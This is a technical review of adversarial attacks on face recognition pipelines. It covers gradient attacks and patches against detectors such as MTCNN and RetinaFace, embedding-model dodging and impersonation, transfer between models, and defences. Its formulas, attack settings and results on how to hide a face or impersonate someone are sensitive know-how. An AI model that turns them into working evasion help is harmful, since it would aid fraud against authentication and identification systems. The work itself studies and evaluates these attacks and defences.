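# Adversarial attacks on face detectors and face embedding models, and what they show about whole face recognition systems

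## How a face recognition system works and what an attack on one part means

A face recognition system compares a face in a photograph or video frame with faces already on record to determine whether they belong to the same person. Phone makers use such systems to unlock devices, banks to approve payments, border agencies to check travellers and police forces to search footage. Current systems generally use two neural networks. A face detector finds the faces in a picture, and an embedding model then turns each face into a vector, a list of numbers that software can compare with the vectors of other faces.

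Face detectors and embedding models, like other neural networks that process images, can give a wrong output when someone deliberately alters the input, sometimes too slightly for anyone to notice. Such an altered input is called an adversarial example. Researchers have built adversarial examples against both kinds of network since the mid-2010s, mostly in separate experiments. Studies of detectors usually end when the detector misses the face, while those of embedding models usually start with a face already found and cropped. A working system runs the detector, then a geometric step, then the embedding model, and finally applies a numerical cut-off. How much an attack on one network tells us about this whole pipeline, from photograph to decision, depends on what each step passes to the next.

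### From photograph to vector

The face detector takes a whole image and outputs boxes around possible faces, each with a confidence score. Many detectors also output landmarks, the coordinates of a few facial points.

*Joint Face Detection and Alignment using Multi-task Cascaded Convolutional Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced MTCNN, one of two detectors that recur throughout this literature. MTCNN works in three stages. First, it copies the photograph at several sizes, so that large and small faces both fit a small fixed window, and a light network proposes candidate boxes. A second network removes most of the false candidates. A third outputs the final box and five landmarks: the two eyes, the nose and the two corners of the mouth. Between stages, the software merges boxes that overlap heavily, which is called non-maximum suppression.

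RetinaFace, which Deng, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *RetinaFace*, presented as a faster single-stage design, starts from a dense grid of preset boxes called anchors, 102,300 of them for a picture of 640 by 640 pixels. Its training loss for each anchor is

$$L = L_{cls} + \lambda_1 p^* L_{box} + \lambda_2 p^* L_{pts} + \lambda_3 p^* L_{pixel}$$

The first term penalises a wrong face-or-background score, the second a badly placed box, the third badly placed landmarks, and the last a poor 3D reconstruction of the face. None of these terms depends on whose face it is. The factor $p^*$ equals 1 when the anchor is on a face and 0 otherwise, so only the first term applies to background anchors.

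The system then drops every box whose score falls below a detection threshold. If no boxes remain, the result is a missed detection, and the later steps have no face to process.

For the person in the doorway, the detector returns one box and five landmarks, tilted along with the head. Alignment removes the tilt. The system looks for the rotation $R$, the single scale factor $s$ and the shift $b$ that bring the five detected points $p_i$ as close as possible to five fixed template positions $q_i$:

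$$\min_{s,R,b} \sum_{i=1}^{5} \left\| q_i - (sRp_i + b) \right\|^2$$

The alignment step applies the same transformation to the pixels and cuts out a small square. The square is 112 by 112 pixels for the common ArcFace template and 160 by 160 for FaceNet, an older embedding model. In the 256-pixel test photographs used in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026), alignment shrank a region about 199 pixels wide to 112, so each pixel of the crop represents an area nearly 1.8 pixels across in the original. Any pattern an attacker adds to the photograph shrinks by the same factor before it reaches the embedding model.

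Alignment affects accuracy a good deal. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, cite the FaceNet developers' finding that alignment raised accuracy from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of the errors. The quality of the landmarks matters too. According to *Face Detection with Feature Pyramids and Landmarks* (2019), RetinaFace's developers raised verification accuracy on four benchmarks just by replacing MTCNN with their detector. The detector's position errors therefore affect the embedding model's output.

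The crop now goes to the embedding model. ArcFace, from Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, is the standard example. During training the network carries an extra final layer with one weight vector for each person in the training set, about 85,000 people in one of the collections the developers used. For a face of person $y$ the loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{j\neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

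Here $s$ is a fixed scaling constant, set to 64 and unrelated to the scale factor in alignment. The angle $\theta_j$ lies between the face's vector and the weight vector of person $j$. Deng and his co-authors set the margin $m$ to 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The loss adds this margin to the angle between a face and its own person's weight vector, so the network has to bring the two closer together to compensate. Training this way bunches faces of one person together and keeps faces of different people well apart. After training, the developers discard the final layer and keep the 512 numbers that fed it. The system can then enrol people who never appeared in the training data, because it needs only their vectors and not a network output for each person.

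### From vector to decision

To compare two faces the system usually computes the cosine similarity of their vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means the two vectors are more alike. Some systems use the straight-line distance instead. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos(a,b)$, so an attack that pushes two vectors apart by one measure also does so by the other. The embedding model, the similarity measure and the threshold together make up the matcher.

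How the system uses the score depends on the task. In verification, it compares one face with one other, such as a traveller's face at the gate with the photograph in their passport. In identification, it compares one face, the probe, with every face in a gallery of known people and reports the best match or matches, if any score highly enough.

Operators usually choose the match threshold based on the false accept rate, the share of pairs of different people that the matcher wrongly accepts. They score many such pairs and set the threshold so that only the chosen share scores above it. For example, suppose an operator scores 1,000 pairs of different people. The two highest scores are 0.46 and 0.42, the tenth highest is 0.31 and the eleventh is 0.29. A threshold of 0.30 accepts 10 pairs, a false accept rate of 1%, while raising it to 0.44 reduces that to one pair, or 0.1%.

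Real thresholds differ a lot between models. Parlayıcı and colleagues calibrated four embedding models to a 1% false accept rate on aligned crops from 500 photographs, which make 124,750 pairs, and obtained thresholds from 0.179 for a model called IR152 to 0.467 for FaceNet. A similarity of 0.3 is therefore a match for one model and a clear rejection for another, and a raw score in an attack paper means little without the model's own threshold. (Some papers have copied thresholds from earlier work instead of calibrating them, which distorts their success rates.)

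Strict thresholds cause a system to reject some genuine pairs even without an attack. The *RetinaFace* paper reports that a system using RetinaFace for the crops and ArcFace for the vectors accepted 89.59% of genuine pairs on IJB-C, a hard benchmark, at a false accept rate of one in a million, so about one genuine pair in ten failed to match. An experiment that counts failed matches as attack successes needs that baseline for comparison.

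False accepts matter more in identification, because each search makes many comparisons. In another invented example, a system compares a stranger's face with a gallery of 500 people at a false accept rate of 1% per comparison. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false match would be $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99%. At 0.1% it would still be about 39%. A system with a large gallery therefore needs a much stricter threshold than a phone does. An attack that succeeds in a one-to-one test at a 1% false accept rate may fail or become easier in a search, depending on the attacker's goal.

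### How attackers compute an adversarial example

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described adversarial examples as inputs with small, worst-case changes that make a model give a wrong answer with high confidence. "Small" needs a definition, and the most common one limits each colour value separately. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one, the attacker must keep

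$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

which means that no colour value moves by more than $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 8$ on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Every pixel in the picture may change, but none by much.

Goodfellow and his co-authors used a simple linear model to explain why such small changes can matter. The model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, an attacker who moves every input by the maximum allowed amount $\epsilon$, in the direction of its weight's sign, shifts the total by $\epsilon m n$. A larger picture has more inputs, so the total shifts further even though $\epsilon$ stays the same. A 112 by 112 colour crop has 37,632 values. With weights averaging 0.01 in size (an invented figure) and a limit of 8/255, the total moves by almost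 12. Random noise of the same size would move it by zero on average, because the positive and negative changes cancel. The researchers argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

The trick is the fast gradient sign method. For a model with weights $\theta$, correct answer $y$ and loss $J$, the attacker computes

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

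To take one step, the attacker runs the image through the model, computes the loss, and uses backpropagation to find how the loss would respond to a change in each pixel value. Developers normally use the same procedure to work out how to adjust the model's weights. The attacker keeps only the sign of each response and moves every pixel value by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. With $\epsilon = 8$, a value of 120 with a positive sign becomes 128. A value of 252 would become 260, which is above the maximum of 255, so the attacker sets it to 255. To steer the model towards a chosen wrong answer $t$, the attacker computes the loss for $t$ and subtracts the step instead of adding it, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes.

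The single step is quick but crude, because the gradient at the original image may point the wrong way a short distance off. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time. With $\mathcal{L}$ now standing for a loss that the attacker wants to lower,

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x_k))\big)$$

After every step, the projection $\Pi$ pulls back any value that is more than $\epsilon$ from the original or outside the valid range. Attackers often begin from a small random change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) reports that an early version of the method, without the random start, already beat the single-step attack. One attack in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) used settings typical for faces,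 with $\epsilon = 8$ and 100 steps of 0.12 each. Without the projection, a value that moved the same way at every step would change by 12 levels, but the projection limits the change to 8. That attack also added momentum, a running total of past gradients that keeps the direction of the steps steadier.

A patch attack may change only one region of the image, such as a sticker or the frame of a pair of glasses, but the pixels inside that region may take any value. *Simultaneous Adversarial Attacks On Multiple Face Recognition System Components* (Singh, Kakizaki and Araki, 2023) tested this with printed-looking eyeglass frames on digital photographs, keeping projected gradient descent and setting $\epsilon$ to the full range of pixel values. The change is plainly visible, and the size and position of the patch limit the attacker.

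Patches appeal to researchers because a person could in principle wear one, and that raises a problem that a digital file does not have. A camera records the same object at a new angle, distance and brightness each time, and a pattern that depends on exact pixel values tends to fail. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, answered with expectation over transformation. In place of the loss on one fixed image, the attacker lowers the average loss over a chosen distribution $T$ of random changes $t$:

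$$\min_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\mathcal{L}(t(x'))\big]$$

Nobody can compute that average exactly, so at each step the attacker draws a few random rotations, sizes and lighting levels and averages their gradients. Athalye's group also added a penalty for visible difference from the original.

Their evidence came from ordinary objects, not faces. A standard image classifier gave 1,000 altered pictures the attacker's chosen label under 96.4% of random transformations on average. They also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59. The results showed that one object could fool a network from many viewpoints, but that the attack's success rate fell much more for some objects than for others between simulation and photographs. An alteration that has to work under a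 wider range of changes also generally has to be larger, which makes it more visible.

### Three goals and two kinds of access

Attackers of a face recognition system can have different goals, and papers do not name them consistently. In a missed detection, every box over the real face scores below the detector's threshold. In dodging, the detector finds the face but the matcher no longer links it with its owner. Singh, Kakizaki and Araki call this evasion, and Kilany and Mahfouz call it obfuscation. In impersonation, the matcher links the face with a particular other person. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) defines dodging as having the face misidentified as anyone else. That definition fits a classifier that must always choose an identity, but a matcher with a threshold can also return "no match", which is enough for most attackers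 who want to dodge.

In the general notation for classifiers, where $\delta$ is the change the attacker adds and $\mathbb{S}$ the set of changes allowed, impersonation of a target $y_t$ means

$$\min_{\delta \in \mathbb{S}} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y_t), \qquad y_t \neq y_{true}$$

The corresponding equation in Singh and colleagues has $y_{true}$ where $y_t$ belongs. Taken literally, it would produce an image that the model recognises more firmly as the attacker. This is evidently a slip, since the surrounding sentence and the loss used later both refer to the target. That loss works on vectors, because an embedding model does not output labels. The attacker minimises the distance $\|f(x+\delta) - f(x_t)\|$, where $f$ is the embedding model and $x_t$ is a photograph of the target. For dodging, the attacker maximises the distance to their own registered photograph.

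Raising the threshold makes dodging easier and impersonation harder. The invented operator described earlier has thresholds of 0.30 and 0.44. If a dodging attack leaves a similarity of 0.38 to the attacker's own photograph, and an impersonation attack reaches 0.38 to a target's, both scores count as matches at 0.30 and only the impersonation succeeds, while at 0.44 neither is a match and only the dodging succeeds.

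| Threshold | False accept rate | Dodging attack ends at 0.38 | Impersonation attack ends at 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1% | fails, still matches | succeeds |
| 0.44 | 0.1% | succeeds | fails, no match |

A stricter face recognition system makes it harder to impersonate someone else but easier to avoid being recognized. Any report of an attack's success rate should therefore state the attacker's goal, the system's false accept rate, and the component attacked.

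An account of an attack should also state what the attacker knew. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, so they usually make the adversarial example on a surrogate model they can access and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Vakhshiteh and colleagues note that transfer gets harder as the two models become less alike, so it is harder between different architectures than between models that share an architecture but were trained on different data. White-box results are close to a worst case for the defender. Black-box results are better evidence of what an outsider could do to a commercial product, but only if the product resembles the targets tested.

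An attacker can also have more access to some parts of the pipeline than to others. Croft and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the embedding model but varied the face detector that cropped the picture. This set-up would count as white-box if only the embedding model were considered, even though the attacker did not know the detector, an important part of the system.

### What one failure does to the whole system

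Whether a missed detection helps the attacker depends on what the operator does when the detector finds no face. On a street camera nothing happens, so a person who wanted to go unrecognised has succeeded. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, who study people protecting their own photographs, count a missed detection as a success for the same reason. A system at a gate may have what Singh and his co-authors call a "no face alarm", which alerts the operator to the attacker. An impersonator always needs the detector to find the altered face so that it reaches the matcher.

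Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the detector finds 80% of the attacked faces and the attack on the embedding model works on 90% of the detected faces. On the street camera, dodging succeeds in 92% of attempts (the 20% that the detector misses, plus 90% of the other 80%). At the gate with the alarm, it succeeds in only 72%. Impersonation succeeds in 72% in either place. An experiment on ready-made crops would have given 90% in every case. Even that 90% is uncertain, because the attacker's pattern may change how the detector crops the face, and the attack was designed for a particular crop.

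### Why researchers attacked the parts separately

Some of the reasons are technical. A detector gives scores, boxes and landmarks for thousands of positions, and an attacker has to lower every score that would reveal the face. An embedding model gives a single vector, which the attacker moves towards or away from another vector. The two attacks therefore use losses that have little in common. The inputs also differ, since the detector receives the full photograph and the embedding model receives a small aligned square. The steps between the two networks include discrete choices, such as which boxes to keep, and gradients do not pass easily through them.

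The available datasets also made it easier to study detection and matching separately. WIDER FACE, the usual dataset for detectors, has 393,703 marked faces in 32,203 pictures but no identities, so it can't be used to measure matching. Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra list LFW, CASIA-WebFace, MegaFace, VGGFace2 and CelebA as the usual datasets for attacks on face recognition, all chosen for research on identifying people. Croft and his co-authors observed in 2025 that much of this work used faces already cropped, aligned and resized. A researcher who starts from such files can test an embedding model thoroughly without running a detector.

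In 2023, Singh, Kakizaki and Araki described earlier research as concentrated mainly on single components, either the detector or the matcher, and proposed attacks on both at once. This description helped justify their own paper, and it has exceptions. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın point out that LowKey, a 2021 tool for protecting photographs on social media, already computed its changes through a detection and alignment step. But LowKey used that step to give the embedding model the right crop and did not try to fool the detector, so the 2023 description holds up reasonably well on the narrower question of which components were attacked.

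## Small pixel changes that make a detector miss a face

Many of the boxes that a face detector scores lie over the same face, and an attacker who wants to hide that face has to bring all of them below the detection threshold. If $F$ is the set of candidate boxes that cover the face, $c_j$ the confidence score of box $j$ and $\tau$ the threshold, the altered image $x'$ must satisfy

$$\max_{j\in F} c_j(x') < \tau$$

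To hide a face, an attack has to lower the scores of all the high-scoring boxes over it, because the detector can use any of them to find the face. In non-maximum suppression, the software keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes any box that overlaps it heavily. It measures overlap as intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose three heavily overlapping boxes over one face score 0.98, 0.95 and 0.91. Normally the software keeps only the first. If an attack lowers only that box's score, to 0.10, the software keeps the 0.95 box and still finds the face. For this reason Li, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight*, computed their attack on all the candidate boxes, before non-maximum suppression.

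### Three detector designs and their gradients

A detector's design determines how easily an attacker can compute the right pixel changes. In the early 2000s, Paul Viola and Michael Jones developed the oldest design that was still in common use when this research began. A Viola-Jones detector slides a window over the picture and passes each position through a chain of classifiers, the simplest first. A window counts as a face only if every classifier accepts it, so an attacker needs to fool just one. Each classifier adds up the results of many small tests, each of which compares one hand-built brightness feature with a fixed cut-off. A small change to a pixel usually leaves every result the same, so the score's gradient is zero almost everywhere.

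In 2016, a team better known for its printed eyeglass frames got round this by replacing each yes-or-no vote with a smooth curve. The attacker looks for a change $r$ to the image $x$ that minimises

$$\sum_{i}\Big[(\tilde a_i-\hat a_i)\,\mathrm{sig}\big(k(f_i(x+r)-b_i)\big)+\hat a_i\Big]-T+c\,|r|$$

Test $i$ adds $\tilde a_i$ to the total if its feature $f_i$ exceeds the cut-off $b_i$, and $\hat a_i$ otherwise. $T$ is the total a window needs to pass, and $c$ sets the penalty for a large change. The function $\mathrm{sig}$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $k$ controls how sharply it rises. When a feature is 0.1 above its cut-off, the function's value is 0.73 for $k=10$ and almost exactly 1 for $k=100$. A high $k$ makes the function match the real detector more closely but leaves less slope for the attacker to follow.

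The team tried this on 20 frontal photographs of public figures from the PubFig collection, changing only pixels on the face. The detector missed 19 of the 20 faces. The changes to a pixel's three colour values came to 16 on average, which the researchers considered relatively high and noticeable. They then digitally added accessories, including a blond wig, a winter hat and eyeglasses, and computed the changes again. With the accessories, the detector missed all 20 faces, and the average change fell to 3. The team did not test the accessories on real people in front of a camera.

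MTCNN replaced the hand-built features with three neural networks, P-Net, R-Net and O-Net, which run in that order, one per stage. P-Net's window is only 12 by 12 pixels, so a face 120 pixels wide fits it on a copy of the picture shrunk to a tenth of its width, where each pixel averages about 100 pixels of the original. An attacker's pattern that alternates between slightly lighter and slightly darker pixels mostly cancels out in that average. The pattern also has to work on neighbouring copies. *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system* (Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues, 2019) uses common settings in which each copy is 0.709 times the width of the one before.

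Each of MTCNN's three networks has usable gradients, but the software between them discards boxes, merges others and cuts out new crops. This makes it harder for an attacker to work out how a pixel affects O-Net's score for a box than how it affects P-Net's. Kaziakhmedov and colleagues therefore attacked only P-Net's face score, because R-Net and O-Net never receive a face that P-Net fails to propose. They wrote that nobody had yet published an attack on MTCNN, and suggested that its cascade probably made it robust. Their success with printed patches counts against that explanation. Although the cascade complicates the gradients, it also lets an attacker succeed by fooling only the first network. *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling* (2024) cites a later attack on MTCNN, from 2022, that combined perturbations at several scales.

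Anchor-based detectors are the most convenient for an attacker who has the weights. Faster R-CNN, a general object detector that researchers have retrained for faces, works in two stages. A region proposal network scores the anchors, and a second stage classifies the highest-scoring boxes and adjusts their positions. RetinaFace scores all its anchors in one pass. In both, the attacker can use backpropagation to calculate how each pixel affects each box's score, and can leave the final threshold and non-maximum suppression out of the calculation.

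In a two-stage detector, altering the picture can change which boxes the detector proposes, so new boxes may appear over the face after an attacker suppresses the original ones. Li and colleagues ran the detector again after every update and attacked whichever boxes it now proposed. They stopped when no box covered a real face, or after 200 rounds.

### A generator trained against Faster R-CNN

Computing a separate attack for every photograph takes time. Bose and Aarabi (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Face Detectors using Neural Net based Constrained Optimization*, instead trained a second neural network, a generator $G$, to produce the changes. It takes a photograph $x$ and outputs a perturbation, which the attacker adds to the photograph to get $x'$. The detector's weights stay fixed throughout, and the training adjusts only the generator's, using the loss

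$$L_G=\|x-x'\|_2^2+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(Z_i^{\text{face}}-Z_i^{\text{background}}\big)^+$$

The first term penalises visible change. In the second, $Z_i$ stands for the detector's raw scores for proposal $i$, and the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. A proposal with a face score of 4 and a background score of 1 adds 3 to the sum. Once its background score is higher than its face score it adds nothing, and the generator can concentrate on the boxes that still look like faces. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order. Minimising that version would make the boxes look more like faces, so it is almost certainly a misprint.)

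The constant $\lambda$ balances keeping the changes small against making the detector miss the face. At 0.0001, the pictures hardly changed and the detector still found the faces, while at 10 the changes were easy to see. Bose and Aarabi also found that the generator learned properly only if they took several steps on one photograph before moving to the next. They ignored proposals with a face probability below 70%, because the many weak proposals gave a poor training signal.

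The detector was trained on WIDER FACE. Bose and Aarabi tested the attack on 600 cropped photographs from 300-W, a dataset made for locating facial landmarks, half of them taken indoors and half outdoors. At a detection threshold of 70%, the detector found 597 faces before the attack and 3 afterwards. At 50% it found 599 before and 8 after, and at 99% it found 563 before and none after, so lowering the threshold within that range would have recovered few faces. The generator processed 1,000 images in 1.21 seconds, compared with 2.21 seconds for the fast gradient sign method and more than 6,300 seconds for a strong optimisation attack by Carlini and Wagner.

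These numbers come from one detector, whose weights the attacker used. Bose and Aarabi called the attack "semi-whitebox" because the generator needs the detector only during training, but they did not test the images on any other detector. It is also unclear how well the generator works on new faces. Bose and Aarabi present this as a strength but do not specify which photographs they trained it on. Li and colleagues describe it as trained and tested on the same dataset, 300-W. If so, the 0.5% figure may overstate how well the attack works.

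Li's group found no published code for Bose and Aarabi's attack, so they rebuilt it from its description. They measured its effect with "data utility quality", the number of true detections minus false ones, divided by the number of real faces. On 300-W, the rebuilt attack lowered this score from 0.64 to 0.06. It also left visible marks on the skin, although Bose and Aarabi had described their changes as largely imperceptible. The difference may come from the rebuilding, but it is a reason not to take the original claim for granted.

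### Transfer to other detectors

Li and colleagues instead wanted to stop people from collecting someone's photographs to train face-swapping software, so they designed their attack to cause false boxes as well as missed faces. Against a Faster R-CNN face detector built on the VGG16 network, the attack lowered the score on 909 WIDER FACE photographs from 0.81 to −4.89, which means nearly five more false boxes than true ones for each real face. The same altered photographs had much less effect on other detectors. The score fell only from 0.82 to 0.41 for a Faster R-CNN built on a different network, and from 0.92 to 0.71 for PyramidBox, a single-pass detector.

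Computing the pixel changes against four detectors at once helped them work on other detectors too. The scores of three detectors not used in the computation fell from between 0.87 and 0.94 to between −0.26 and −1.72. But all three used VGG16 or ResNet50 as their base network, as did three of the original four. An attacker might do considerably worse against a detector with an unfamiliar base network.

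Few published tests cover more recent detectors. The ten targets in Vakhshiteh and colleagues' 2020 survey were all recognition models or toolkits. There still seems to be no published pixel attack on SCRFD, a newer detector from some of RetinaFace's developers. The fullest recent test is in *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2024), which follows the 2019 paper with the same main title and appeared in a journal at the end of 2025. It covers RetinaFace, the YOLO-based YOLO5Face, and three detectors built on VGG16.

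Zhu's group attacked the detectors' intermediate features rather than their final scores. These features are the numbers that the base network passes to the layers that score and place boxes. The attack estimates which features matter most, then changes the pixels to weaken those and strengthen the unimportant ones. It took ten steps and changed no colour value by more than 8. The table gives each detector's F1 score in per cent, with the detector that supplied the gradients on the left.

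| Perturbation computed on | PyramidBox | S3FD | DSFD | RetinaFace | YOLO5Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 98.7 | 98.0 | 98.6 | 94.0 | 98.4 |
| PyramidBox | 0.4 | 8.3 | 2.9 | 76.8 | 72.2 |
| S3FD | 20.9 | 3.9 | 16.5 | 66.9 | 77.3 |
| DSFD | 11.3 | 9.4 | 5.0 | 70.6 | 70.3 |
| RetinaFace | 97.6 | 96.4 | 98.4 | 0.6 | 89.8 |
| YOLO5Face | 97.1 | 97.0 | 98.3 | 84.2 | 0.3 |

The attack nearly disabled every detector when the attacker had its weights, but otherwise its success depended heavily on the base network. Perturbations transferred easily among the three VGG16 detectors, but those computed on RetinaFace or YOLO5Face barely affected the other models. Zhu and colleagues suspect that these two were too small to be good surrogates. Their RetinaFace used a very light base network, MobileNet-0.25, so the results may not hold for larger versions. They also expect their method to do little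 against older detectors that don't use neural networks, which is consistent with the large pixel changes needed to fool Viola-Jones.

The F1 score combines missed faces with false boxes:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts the faces found, $FP$ the false boxes and $FN$ the faces missed. On 100 faces, a detector that finds 50 and adds no false boxes scores 67%, and so does one that finds all 100 and adds 100 false boxes. RetinaFace's 66.9% under perturbations from S3FD could therefore mean that half the faces were hidden or that none were. The scores below 1% are easier to interpret, because a detector that still found every face would need about 330 false boxes per face to score 0.6%. In a later experiment on video frames, YOLO5Face returned no boxes at all.

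A perturbation also works best on the exact picture the attacker computed it for. On short videos of people who moved little, Zhu and colleagues reduced the average F1 score to 5.5% by computing a new perturbation for every frame. When they reused the first frame's perturbation on the rest, the score was 39.9%. All these attacks require access to the image file. Someone uploading a photograph has that access, but someone walking past a camera does not, which is one reason for the interest in printed patterns. In *Got My "Invisibility" Patch*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025) aimed such patterns at detectors whose weights the attacker does not know.

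### Compression, resizing and purifiers

Ordinary image processing often fails to erase these small changes. JPEG compression discards fine detail, but at a quality of 75 it raised the share of faces found in Bose and Aarabi's test only from 0.5% to 5%. The detector found most of the faces only at very low quality. The newer attack held up at least as well, with detectors' F1 scores still around 10% at a quality of 50. Zhu and colleagues also imitated the processing that Facebook and Twitter apply to uploads, and no detector gained more than 1.1 points. Randomly shrinking the images to as little as half their size also made little difference. Heavy blurring did work against the 2019 attack by Li and colleagues, which had almost no effect once the blur's standard deviation exceeded 2 pixels.

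The most effective defence in Zhu's test was NRP, a neural network trained to remove adversarial changes before the detector runs. It brought RetinaFace back to 54.5%, YOLO5Face to 72.5% and the three VGG16 detectors to between 78.5% and 86.2%. These figures may overstate how well NRP works, because the attacker had not prepared for it. An attacker who knew about NRP could include it in the gradient calculation. The paper gives no scores for clean photographs passed through NRP, so its effect on detection in those photographs is unknown.

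An operator could instead try to identify and reject altered images, for example with a classifier trained on clean and adversarial images. Kilany and Mahfouz report that attackers can get past many such schemes. Their survey is about face verification, and there is little evidence on how these classifiers would perform if run before a face detector.

### Faces that the detector still finds

*Spoofing 2D Face Detection* (2016), an early paper on attacking the Viola-Jones detector, conceded that "it is the ability to fool facial recognition that matters" and gave simplicity as a reason for studying detectors first. It also argued that any attack on recognition must begin by fooling the detector. This is wrong for impersonation, because the attacker needs the detector to find their face.

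None of the detector experiments described here ran an embedding model on the faces the detector still found. After JPEG compression, the detector still found about 30 of Bose and Aarabi's 600 faces. An embedding model might have matched those faces to the correct records, since the attacker had designed the changes to fool the detector. It might also have failed to match them if the detector placed the box or the landmarks badly enough to spoil the alignment.

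Detection scores don't show how accurately a box is placed, because they count a box as correct even when it is some way off. Li and colleagues treated a candidate as lying on a face if its IoU with the face's box was at least 0.3. If both boxes are squares of the same size, one can be shifted sideways by half its width and still meet that threshold, so a crop taken from it could cut off half the face. None of the studies measured how far the landmarks moved, although alignment depends on them.

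Zhu and colleagues tested how attacks on a detector affected face-swapping models that used its output, and found that the swapped faces came out much worse. But they gave those models a randomly chosen detected box, or a black image when the detector found nothing. The poor results therefore reflect missing faces and false boxes. They don't show whether a matcher would still recognise a face that the detector had found but placed slightly wrong.

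## Visible patches that hide a face from a detector

An attacker without access to the image file can still wear a patch. Researchers have pasted patches onto digital photographs of faces, stuck printed ones to cheeks and medical masks, and filled the background behind a person with them.

Covering part of a face, even with a blank sticker, can make a detector miss the face. To show that an adversarial patch's pattern matters, an experiment has to compare the patch with an ordinary one of the same size in the same place, which not every study has done.

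### One pattern for every face

Yang, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, computed a universal patch, a single pattern that an attacker can paste onto any face without recomputing it for each person. Their main target was a single-pass detector they called the Single Level Network (SLN). It places square anchors of 16, 32, 64 and 128 pixels every 4 pixels across the image and gives each anchor a face score. The patch covered a quarter of each face's box, at the top, over the forehead.

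The basic method, Patch-IoU, chooses which anchors to attack by their overlap with a real face. An anchor counts if its IoU with the face's box is above 0.6, which is also the rule that SLN's developers used to label anchors as faces during training. If $N$ anchors qualify and $S_i$ is the face score of anchor $i$, the attacker looks for the patch $P$ that maximises

$$L(P)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log S_i$$

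An anchor with a score of 0.99 adds 0.01 to the sum, a score of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a score of 0.01 adds 4.6. Raising $L$ therefore means lowering the scores of the anchors on the face. The same patch goes onto every face in the WIDER FACE training photographs, so over the 100 passes through the data, training removes changes that help on one face but hurt on most others.

### Covering a face and fooling the detector

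Yang and colleagues tested the patch on the WIDER FACE validation photographs and counted a face as found only if the detector's score for it reached 0.99. The table gives results for the easy subset as percentages. Recall is the share of real faces that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its boxes that are on real faces.

| Pasted onto each face | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
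| nothing | 99.0 | 73.4 |
| random noise | 99.1 | 54.9 |
| picture of an object (four tested) | 98.9 to 99.1 | 51.8 to 55.2 |
| photograph of another face (three tested) | 51.8 to 98.4 | 30.2 to 39.5 |
| optimised patch that began as noise | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The random noise lowered recall by 18.5 points just by covering the forehead. Optimising the pattern lowered it by another 52.2 points. About a quarter of the total fall is therefore due to covering the forehead, and comparing only the first and last rows would wrongly attribute that part to the algorithm.

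The threshold affects these numbers too. At 0.99, SLN misses more than a quarter of the easy faces even without a patch. Many systems use a lower threshold, such as the 0.6 and 0.7 common for MTCNN, and would find more faces both with and without the patch. The researchers tabulated recall only at 0.99, so it is hard to say how much of the patch's effect would remain at a lower threshold.

In the paper's table, pasting an ordinary face photograph onto a real face reduced recall to between 30% and 40%, well below the figure for noise, even though the photographs were not optimised. This contradicts the paper's text, which reports no significant drop in recall.

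### Why the patches came to look like faces

Yang and colleagues started the optimisation from noise, from pictures of objects such as a lemon and a parachute, and from photographs of faces. The patch ended up looking like a face each time. It also did when they made the patch smaller, moved it to the middle or bottom of the face, gave the detector a different base network, or replaced SLN with one of three other detector designs. They concluded that the patches resembled faces from looking at them and because detectors drew boxes around the patches.

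Those boxes explain the precision of 2.7%. The effect is clearest over the whole validation set, which includes many tiny faces. Without a patch, SLN found 225 of every 1,000 faces. With the patch it found 14, and the reported precision of 7.3% implies that it also drew about 178 false boxes. The detector still drew nearly as many boxes as before, but almost all of them were in the wrong place. In a complete pipeline, the later steps would crop the patch and pass it to the embedding model. The system would probably report an unknown person, and an alarm for pictures without a face would not go off.

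Part of the explanation is that Patch-IoU leaves out some anchors. A patch that covers a quarter of the face's box has an IoU of 0.25 with that box, so an anchor that fits the patch tightly doesn't meet the 0.6 requirement, and the anchor's score can rise without penalty.

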